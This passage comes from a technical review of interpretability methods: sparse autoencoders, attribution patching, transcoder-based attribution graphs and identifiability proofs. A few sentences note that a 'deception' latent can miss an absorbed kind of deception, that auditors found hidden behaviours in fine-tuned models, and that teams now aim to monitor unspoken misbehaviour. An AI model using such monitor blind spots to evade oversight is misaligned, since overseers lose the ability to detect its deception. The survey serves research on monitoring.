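The reconstruction is still exact and the penalty is lower, provided the "starts with S" latent stays off. This works because "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption. They proved that it lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another, and confirmed it with four artificial features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but learned this kind of exception when one occurred only together with another.

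The measurements in Gemma fit this explanation. Latent 1085's direction has only about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity to a probe for S, but on "short" it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Ablating latent 1085 strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers removed the S component from the latent's direction.

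Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Training with another seed does not prevent it, because absorption lowers the loss in every run. This makes monitoring risky, since a latent labelled "deception" could activate on nearly every example a researcher tries but stay off for one kind of deception that a more specific latent has absorbed.

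### Readable features in untrained networks

Latents can have accurate labels even when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same average and spread. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE. To score a label, the researchers marked tokens in a text and asked a model to judge from the label alone which markings were correct.

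The scores for trained and random networks overlapped across the layers of the largest model, but the trained network scored higher in smaller models. As a control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding in a trained network with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. The labels then scored close to chance.

The likely explanation is that even a network with random weights turns the same word into the same embedding each time, and enough of that embedding survives through the layers for an SAE to find a latent for the word. The label "activates on *Tuesday*" is then correct, but it describes the input rather than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. The number grew with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract things, but stayed low in random networks.

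The SAE may have made no mistake here, because a random network does pass on information about its input. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and also that some latents in trained networks clearly reflect learned computation. They object to using average label scores as evidence of learned computation. Reproducibility is a better test of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the stable share collapsed, although the labels could still score highly.

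### Simplifications that fail on new inputs

SAEs are one of many ways to replace a complicated activation with a simpler one, and researchers usually judge the replacement on data similar to the data they fitted it to. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens on other data. It covers simpler methods, such as clustering and keeping only the main directions of variation, but not SAEs.

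Their first models were two-layer transformers trained on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open. The trained models did this perfectly on familiar patterns, almost perfectly on new patterns, and about 75% of the time on nesting deeper than any in training.

Friedman and colleagues then simplified the queries and keys in the second attention layer by keeping only their main directions, which they found using 1,000 training strings. As few as four dimensions reproduced nearly all of the model's predictions on familiar patterns, but the simplified model often disagreed with the original on new ones. Even with eight dimensions, it failed at some depths where the original succeeded, such as 11 and 12. The main directions captured whether the depth was odd or even, which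 is often enough for easy strings, but lost finer distinctions that the model needed for harder ones.

A simplification can also perform better than the model it replaces. In another version, the researchers made the attention head put all its weight on the token with the highest score. This version matched the original on every test except deep nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who studied only this version would have overestimated the real model's accuracy on unfamiliar input.

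The same problem appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Keeping only the main directions of an attention head changed more predictions in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The largest gap came from a head that copies names used earlier in the program. Simplifying it left 75% of the correct predictions of repeated names unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. However, there was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket.

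Friedman and colleagues used small models and simplified one head at a time. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of the gap, but it can still omit a feature that varies little, even if the data include that feature. The same objection applies to SAEs, because their training loss also favors whatever contributes most to the activations in the training text.

### SAEs against simpler tools

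SAEs have mostly not detected things better than the alternatives. If they had, these flaws would matter little to someone who only wanted a good detector. No SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested identified first letters as well as an ordinary linear probe. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probes under conditions where a ready-made list of concepts ought to help, such as scarce data, wrong labels and test data that differ from the training data. Probes built on SAE latents beat standard methods on some datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

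Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 report, *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (listed in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*). By that December, the team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to what it called pragmatic interpretability, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

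Defenders of SAEs reply that these comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only find concepts that somebody has already thought of. An SAE needs no labels and can find concepts nobody was looking for, which researchers can then test by other means. Absorption does little harm to this use, since a latent with exceptions is still a good lead. Seed dependence is a bigger problem because any single run may miss the interesting latent, but researchers can train several SAEs. The results on random networks are a reason to distrust a lead until an intervention has confirmed it.

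SAEs don't need labels, which is an advantage over probes but not over neurons. Using neurons also doesn't require training a second network, and Arora and colleagues found that neuron circuits were just as sparse as SAE circuits. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. If Cammarata is right that networks are mostly readable as they are, an SAE adds a layer of approximation for little gain, but neurons will not be enough if superposition is common.

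In late 2026, SAEs remain in wide use. In a November survey of the field, Shone and Dunlap list SAEs and transcoders, a related kind of learned dictionary, among the main bases for current tools, and note that few tools use neurons. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) called SAEs "a valuable tool" in June while introducing a new variant. But fewer large teams now aim for the complete list of features that SAEs were once expected to provide. On 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's team said it had shifted from decomposing whole models towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't put into words.

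## Attribution scores for inputs, components and circuits

To find which of a model's features or neurons produced a particular answer, researchers compute attributions, which score how much each input or component contributed to the output. Ablating every candidate in turn would give such scores, but large models have too many candidates, so most methods estimate the effects from gradients. This is faster but adds errors that exact ablation and patching don't have.

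### When the gradient is zero

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as the input changes slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the input's value gives a simple attribution score, which fails when the output has levelled off. Take

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

which rises until $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is 0, so the score is 0. Yet setting $x$ to 0 takes the output from 1 to 0. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change, but the researcher wanted to know the effect of a large one. This problem is known as saturation.

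Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$. For a straight path,

$$\mathrm{IG} = (x-x')\int_0^1 f'\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is the whole change in the output.

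The score now depends on the baseline. A baseline of 1 gives a score of 0, and a baseline of −1 gives a score of 2. Both scores are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines, just as ablations with different replacement values make different comparisons. If the baseline for an image is solid black, a black pixel scores 0 even when it belongs to the object, because $x-x'$ is 0.

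With several inputs, the scores also depend on the path. Let $f(x_1,x_2) = 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$, with both inputs at 1 and both baselines at 0. Integrated gradients along a straight line gives each input a score of 0.5. This score doesn't predict the effect of deleting one input, which is zero because the other input alone keeps the output at 1. *EAP-GP* (2025) defines the method for any path, and a path that raises $x_1$ first and then $x_2$ gives $x_1$ all the credit.

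### Heat maps and attention weights

Researchers who study image classifiers often display attribution scores as a heat map, with the highest-scoring pixels brightest. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and recomputed the heat maps. With some methods the maps barely changed, although this had erased everything the networks had learned. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a picture will look sensible whichever network it came from. Maps made from plain gradients did change, so the test counts against particular methods, not heat maps in general. Passing the test shows only that a map depends on the weights.

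*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other weaknesses of these maps. Small changes to an image can alter its map without changing the model's prediction. There is also an impossibility theorem showing that no attribution method can meet a set of intuitive requirements across broad classes of model.

In 2019 Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested attention weights, which had seemed to offer a simpler explanation of predictions because the network computes them itself. They mainly used recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. The weights often agreed poorly with gradient scores and with the effect of deleting words. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that left a prediction almost unchanged.

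Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied the same year that those alternative weights were too easy to find. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each input while holding the rest of the network fixed, so no trained model had to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair test would train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention weights, and they found this harder on some datasets. They also said an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

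In a transformer, an attention weight shows how much a head reads from a position, but the head's contribution also depends on the value at that position. Li and Subramani examined a head in Llama-3.2-3B that gives the marker at the start of the text 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. This difference in attention doesn't mean that the marker contains most of the information the model needs.

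### Attribution patching

Exact activation patching requires a separate run of the model for each component, or for each connection between two components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. For a component $c$, with a clean prompt $x$ and a corrupted prompt $x'$, the score is

$$\hat e_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c},$$

where $a_c$ is the component's activation and $L$ is a measure of the output, such as the logit difference. The score is the change in the activation multiplied by how strongly the output responds to small changes in it. One run on each prompt and one gradient calculation are enough to score the whole network.

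*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) uses this formula to build circuits. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every connection and keeps the $k$ connections with the largest absolute scores. The researcher chooses $k$, so the method returns a circuit of the requested size even if the model has no compact mechanism for the task.

Saturation also affects gradient-based scores for a model's connections. Many researchers would like to measure the effect of a patch by KL divergence, which compares the model's whole output distribution before and after the patch. On the clean run the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is at its minimum of 0. Every gradient is zero at that minimum, so every connection would score 0.

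*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) solves this by combining EAP with integrated gradients, and calls the result EAP-IG. It blends the two prompts' embeddings, $z$ and $z'$, in several proportions and averages the gradients:

$$\hat e_c^{\,\mathrm{IG}} = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac1m \sum_{k=0}^{m-1} \frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z-z')\big)}{\partial a_c}.$$

The usual number of steps, $m$, is 5. For the one-input function above, with a clean value of 2 and a corrupted value of 0, the five points are 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. The gradient is 1 at the first three and 0 at the other two, so its average is 0.6 and the estimate is $-2 \times 0.6 = -1.2$. The true change is −1, and plain attribution patching gives 0.

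The estimate is rougher in a real network. The blending takes place in the embeddings, and the activations deeper in the model don't follow a straight line as the embeddings change. The blended embeddings also don't correspond to any text. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that EAP and EAP-IG both need a corrupted prompt that lines up with the clean one, which is easy to write for a sentence about Mary and John but much harder for an essay.

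### Two methods, two circuits

Li and Subramani compared circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP). RelP multiplies the same difference in activations as EAP-IG by a modified gradient, which holds attention patterns and normalisation factors constant and uses simplified slopes for the nonlinear functions. They studied five models with two to four billion parameters on six tasks, including two-digit addition, indirect object identification and school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the top-scoring 10% of components. A task's circuit consisted of the components kept on at least half of its prompts.

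The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in at least one. EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23 on average, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. If each circuit had 20 components, the two methods' circuits would share about 7, and EAP-IG's circuits for different tasks would share about 14. Changing the method therefore altered an EAP-IG circuit more than changing the task did. RelP's circuits for different tasks overlapped less than EAP-IG's, though still substantially.

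On most tasks, ablating the task's circuit did more damage than ablating a comparable random set, which is the usual test of importance, but the damage was not specific to that task.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's (percentage points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

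When circuits are made of attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating the circuit for science questions, for example, would harm addition about as much as ablating addition's own circuit. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific, but few neurons recurred from one prompt to the next. The indirect-object task was an exception, since ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. In Gemma-2-2B, latents from sparse autoencoders were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent across prompts, so they did not resolve the conflict between specificity and consistency.

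Circuits for different tasks overlap partly because the units are large. Gemma-2-2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 23 components. In the two Gemma models, MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of EAP-IG's circuits. Any two sets of 22 MLP blocks chosen from the 26 share at least 18, whatever the tasks. A smaller cut-off or smaller units would allow the circuits to differ more.

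The overlap may also be real. Li and Subramani suggest that models could reuse general-purpose steps, such as looking up information, in many tasks. The six circuits for Llama-3.2-3B shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Only the addition circuit had a part that was clearly specific to its task. Ablating the components found only in that circuit removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

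### The same method on slightly different data

Circuits can also change when the method stays the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measure how much it varies in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. With exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean, so some of the variation comes from the model and not from the approximation. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

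They then made 100 new versions of each dataset by drawing prompts at random with replacement. Each version repeats some prompts and omits about 37% of the original ones. Circuits built from two such versions had an average overlap of 0.561 across three models and three tasks. The overlap was about 0.8 when they generated new prompts or paraphrased the old ones instead. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from small samples, so more data could reduce it.

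Changing the settings had a larger effect. Méloux and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt. By varying how they averaged the scores and which replacement values they used, they obtained circuits of 10 and 28 connections with only three in common, an overlap of 0.086. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so that measure doesn't favour either one.

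The lowest Jaccard index Méloux and colleagues report, 0.071, is weaker evidence. It comes from the indirect-object task, where a circuit of six connections and a circuit of nine had one connection in common. Both circuits gave a different answer from the model on 69% of prompts, so neither had captured the model's behaviour on the task. The Jaccard index also counts every connection equally, so two circuits could score low even if they agreed on the most important connections and differed only in those near the cut-off, a possibility the paper acknowledges.

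*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found more stability in models that rate text. On one task, rewording the instructions for Qwen2.5-7B gave a circuit that shared 74.9% of its connections with the original, by the same measure of overlap. Circuits from two halves of the same data shared 65–70%, and random circuits less than 5%. Automatic methods therefore find many of the same connections each time, though about a quarter or more change.

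A researcher who has several different circuits might choose the one with the highest faithfulness score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and two other methods, and found that the circuit with the higher score sometimes performed worse on new prompts. This happened even between circuits of the same size from the same method. In one group of misranked pairs, where faithfulness was measured by replacing activations with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse than the other.

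### Graphs of a replacement model

Most of these circuits describe how a model performs a task, averaged over many prompts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which instead show how a model arrived at one particular token. The Anthropic team built them from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP block's output from its input, using a few active latents that the team calls features.

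Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP block and every later one. If $a^k$ lists the feature activations at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\,\ell} = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^k.$$

The team makes a graph in five steps:

1. They train the transcoder on the model's activations and put its predictions in place of the MLP outputs. The result is the replacement model.
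2. For the prompt in question, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model.
3. At each layer and token position, they add an error term equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the predicted one.
4. They compute the weight of each connection by multiplying the first feature's activation by its direct effect on the second. Everything between two features is now linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming connections.
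5. They remove the connections and features with the least influence on the answer, then group similar features by hand.

On its own, the replacement model often predicts a different token from the original model. In an 18-layer model, the largest transcoder produced the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Those prompts were fairly hard, because they were limited to ones the original got right with less than 80% confidence. After step 3, the error terms guarantee a perfect match. If the real output is 5 and the transcoder predicts 3, the error term is 2. A useless transcoder that always predicts 0 would match just as well with an error term of 5.

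A better measure is how much of the graph runs through features instead of error terms. The completeness score is the share of important nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens. The stricter replacement score is the share of the influence that travels from the prompt to the answer without passing through an error term. One of the team's example graphs scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open software library, reports about 0.95 and 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

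The completeness score can stay high when the transcoder no longer fits the model. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a fact in a model and analysed it with the transcoder they had trained before the edit. On prompts about that fact, error terms accounted for what the features missed, and the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 while completeness fell by only about 0.06.

### What the graphs leave out

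Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", and the model continues with "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the answer but doesn't show how the model picked it out. An analysis of induction heads can explain that step. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows information moving from option B to the answer, but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. The team calls its graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like these.

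In other cases, error terms hide the mechanism. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term. The graphs also omit inactive features, so they can miss cases where a model answers because something switched off a "can't answer" feature.

To check the graphs, the team changed features in the original model. For the sum 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size, so this result would fit if the last-digit path had added 9 + 9, which ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

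The graph's estimate of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. The same change to the original and replacement models produced effects one layer later that pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew from layer to layer, so short steps in a graph are more reliable than a long chain of them.

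The case studies are more lenient tests than these comparisons. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features at once, tried several ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. They also kept the attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the experiments could not reveal effects that work by changing attention.

### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders make graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders, one per layer, gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues warned that it can hide real steps. The ordinary transcoders also showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

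*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that training encourages this. Its web version describes a small hand-built network that computes

$$(a \;\mathrm{XOR}\; b)\;\mathrm{AND}\;(c \;\mathrm{XOR}\; d),$$

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer works out the two XORs, and the second combines them. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each recognised one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer directly. A graph based on this transcoder would show one step where the network takes two. In the network itself, cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer.

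The training loss favours such shortcuts because it penalises active features, and an active feature can write to more layers with little added penalty. The penalty depends on the length of the vector formed by concatenating all the feature's output vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length one to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has length $\sqrt{1+1+1+1}=2$, not 4. Activating new features in the later layers would usually increase the penalty more.

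The toy network shows that a transcoder can skip steps, but its 16 inputs are much easier to memorise than language. The evidence from language models is less direct. When the researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on GPT-2 small under matching conditions, the first layer of the cross-layer version often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The ordinary version had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the contributions in cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, while those in ordinary transcoder graphs were spread evenly across layers. The Gemma transcoders came from two different teams, so differences in training may explain part of this result.

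The two kinds of transcoder can also support different conclusions about a model. Gemma-2-2B has memorised the MIT software licence and continues "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" with "sell". The ordinary transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs, which worked together with features for words about selling. Suppressing the verb features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph, which made the completion look like pure memorisation.

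The intervention is good evidence that the verb features affect the output, but not that the rest of the ordinary graph is right. The researchers acknowledge that the model may be using a lookup table and that the intermediate steps may be artifacts of the ordinary transcoders. Anthropic had already used a toy network that computes absolute values to show that transcoders can depart from a network's mechanism. A commenter on the web version objected that the licence example might show only that one feature was missing. Another commenter had tried one of the proposed remedies, penalising each layer's output vector separately, and saw little difference in how active features were spread across the layers.

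### How much of a transcoder belongs to the model

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 publicly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, looking for features that correspond to something in the original MLP blocks. Many features were close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output directions. These "neuron features" were a minority of each transcoder's features, but in later layers they produced around half of all feature activity. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one transcoder.

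The remaining features matched poorly with how the MLP block responds to small changes in its input, and they varied more between training runs. In a transcoder with 32,000 features, about 94% of neuron features had a close match in a second run, compared with roughly 9% of the others. The paper's summary somewhat overstates this in saying that only neuron features have a stable counterpart in the MLP block. In a transcoder with a million features, about 22,000 recurred in a second run, and fewer than half of those were neuron features.

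Shabalin and Piotrowski built a replacement model from neurons, keeping only the strongest and training a single linear correction to their combined output. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a replacement model built from transcoders, although it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems to matter little for the model's behaviour. Without the correction, the neurons did badly, as Ameisen and colleagues had found.

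Transcoders remain better than neurons at representing very specific things. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and looked at the text that most strongly activated the best feature for each. That text contained the phrase 75.6% of the time for transcoders and almost never for neurons. Graphs built from neurons also had lower replacement scores than graphs built from Google DeepMind's transcoders at practical sizes.

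Other 2026 studies suggest which parts of a graph to trust. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image model kept most of its accuracy when transcoders replaced only late layers, but lost accuracy when they replaced every layer at every position. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how models come to represent concepts such as toxicity, using 100 prompts per concept. Graphs for different prompts differed at their edges, but the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. A feature that recurs across many prompts is a better candidate for an ablation experiment than one that appears in a single graph.

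## What proofs show about explanations that fit equally well

A feature that recurs across many prompts can still belong to a wrong explanation, because rival explanations may fit every one of those prompts. This is the problem introduced earlier as non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* defines identifiability in terms of three choices: which questions the explanation has to answer, which explanations the researcher will consider, and how to score a wrong answer. The average error of an explanation $e$ is

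$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(q(N),\,S_e(q))\big],$$

where $q(N)$ is the true answer to question $q$ about the network $N$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that $e$ gives, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. A question might ask for the output on a certain prompt, or for the output after someone sets a certain activation to 0. The explanation is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore.

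### Two paths to one output

Suppose a network copies its input $x$, which is 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1. If we delete just one unit (set it to 0), the output still equals $x$. So both A alone and B alone get a perfect score on a test that keeps a proposed circuit and deletes everything else.

| Input and intervention | Network | "Only A counts" | "Only B counts" | "A and B" | "A or B" |
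|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any input, no intervention | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ | $x$ |
| $x=1$, A set to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $x=1$, B set to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x=0$, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The example contains two different problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the first underspecification. A and B always have the same value on ordinary inputs, so no amount of ordinary data can show whether "A or B" or "A and B" is right, though only one of them is. The second problem is overdetermination. "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true because the network has two sufficient causes, so this problem would remain even if the researcher knew everything about the network.

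The paper recommends allowing fewer kinds of explanation to reduce underspecification, and asking richer questions, usually through more targeted interventions, to deal with overdetermination. In this example, the interventions in the table are enough to resolve both problems. Preferring the simplest explanation would not have helped, since A and B are equally simple and swapping their names leaves the network unchanged. Redundancy in real models is often less symmetric. In GPT-2 small, for instance, the backup heads matter much more once the name movers are removed.

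### Scores that fit opposite behaviours

Attribution methods summarise an input's role in a single number, so many different explanations can fit the same number. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages the effect of adding an input to different sets of the other inputs.

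With only one input, completeness fixes the score. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 1 and two models:

$$f(x)=x, \qquad g(x)=\begin{cases}3x & x\le 0.5\\ 2-x & x>0.5.\end{cases}$$

The models $f$ and $g$ both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives a score of 1 for both. But raising the input slightly above 1 raises $f$ and lowers $g$. If the output were the chance of getting a loan and the input were the applicant's number of credit cards, the applicant could not tell from the score whether another card would help. The same example works with several inputs if the models ignore all but one, because linearity reduces it to the one-input case.

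The theorem covers any pair of behaviours near the input, such as "rising" and "falling", that a user wants to tell apart from the score alone. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour, and the sensitivity the worst-case chance of recognising the second. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin scores 50% on both, and always answering "rising" scores 100% and 0%, so the score is no better than guessing. The proof assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood and that the model could combine either behaviour near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

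This worst-case result guarantees that misleading models exist, but not that training produces them. To see whether it does, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and similar local methods did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method was close to guessing, including methods the theorem doesn't cover, so something else must also make those predictions hard.

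The scores are still meaningful despite the theorem. In the example, a score of 1 correctly gives the change in output between the baseline and the input. EAP-IG similarly estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value from another prompt. But the scores can mislead readers who use them to judge the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of clinical trials that took scores near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's result.

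For questions about small changes, they recommend changing the input and running the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and the user wants to know whether a 5% change in a single feature can move the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs can detect such an effect at least 90% of the time, without false alarms. Testing ten features changed together takes about 20,000 runs, because the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

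*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The core proof takes four lines and has been checked by computer in the proof language Lean. It relies on equally good models being able to depend on different features. If one model uses height in centimetres and another uses nearly the same measurement in inches, a ranking that is faithful to each has to change when one model replaces the other. The ranking could leave the two features unordered, but then it would be incomplete. The theorem affects conclusions about which features matter for a task more than conclusions about one trained model.

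### Every explanation of a tiny network

Examining the inside of the network should narrow the choice. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested how far it does by searching exhaustively through networks small enough for that. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR. They searched in two ways:

- Starting from circuits, they listed the parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fits its activations.
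- Starting from algorithms, they wrote down formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps. A match had to predict the output of every activation swap.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The second search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each formula.

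These totals include several kinds of disagreement, some of them more serious than others. In another XOR network, four of 56 formulas passed the swap test. Two of the four were

$$\neg(A\wedge B)\wedge(A\vee B) \quad\text{and}\quad \neg\big((A\wedge B)\vee\neg(A\vee B)\big),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not". The second is the first rewritten by an elementary rule of logic, and the paper's matches assign their steps to the same neurons with 0 and 1 swapped. The other two formulas form a similar pair. Few people would call these rival theories of the network. However, two neurons in the first hidden layer both carried "A or B", and each formula worked with either one. That is real overdetermination.

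Other labellings differ only in cases that never arise. In one circuit, the output neuron takes input from two earlier neurons, whose values can be (1,1), (0,1) or (1,0). One labelling describes the output as "not the first", and another as "the second and not the first". These differ only at (0,0), which no input produces. Forcing both neurons to 0 would show which description is right, but the circuit search never makes this intervention.

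The algorithm search does intervene, and it leaves far fewer candidates. In one set of runs, it found an average of about 10 matches per network, while the circuit search found about 107,000 labellings. The comparison is rough because the two searches consider different candidates, but it suggests that better tests can remove much of the ambiguity.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that fit equally well rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match for one algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates.

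Nobody can search a language model exhaustively for circuits. Méloux and colleagues could search only the small final layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, and they found 3,209 valid circuits there. They accept that large language models may behave differently, but say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in those models should show why. The evidence from real models, such as the two very different Llama circuits described earlier, is weaker but also suggests that different explanations can fit equally well.

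### Any algorithm in any network

The algorithm search matched each step of a formula to a neuron or a set of neurons. Distributed alignment search, described earlier, also allows directions that mix neurons, but only linear mixtures. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without this restriction a perfect match always exists between any network and any algorithm, under five assumptions:

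1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
4. The network has enough neurons and layers to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

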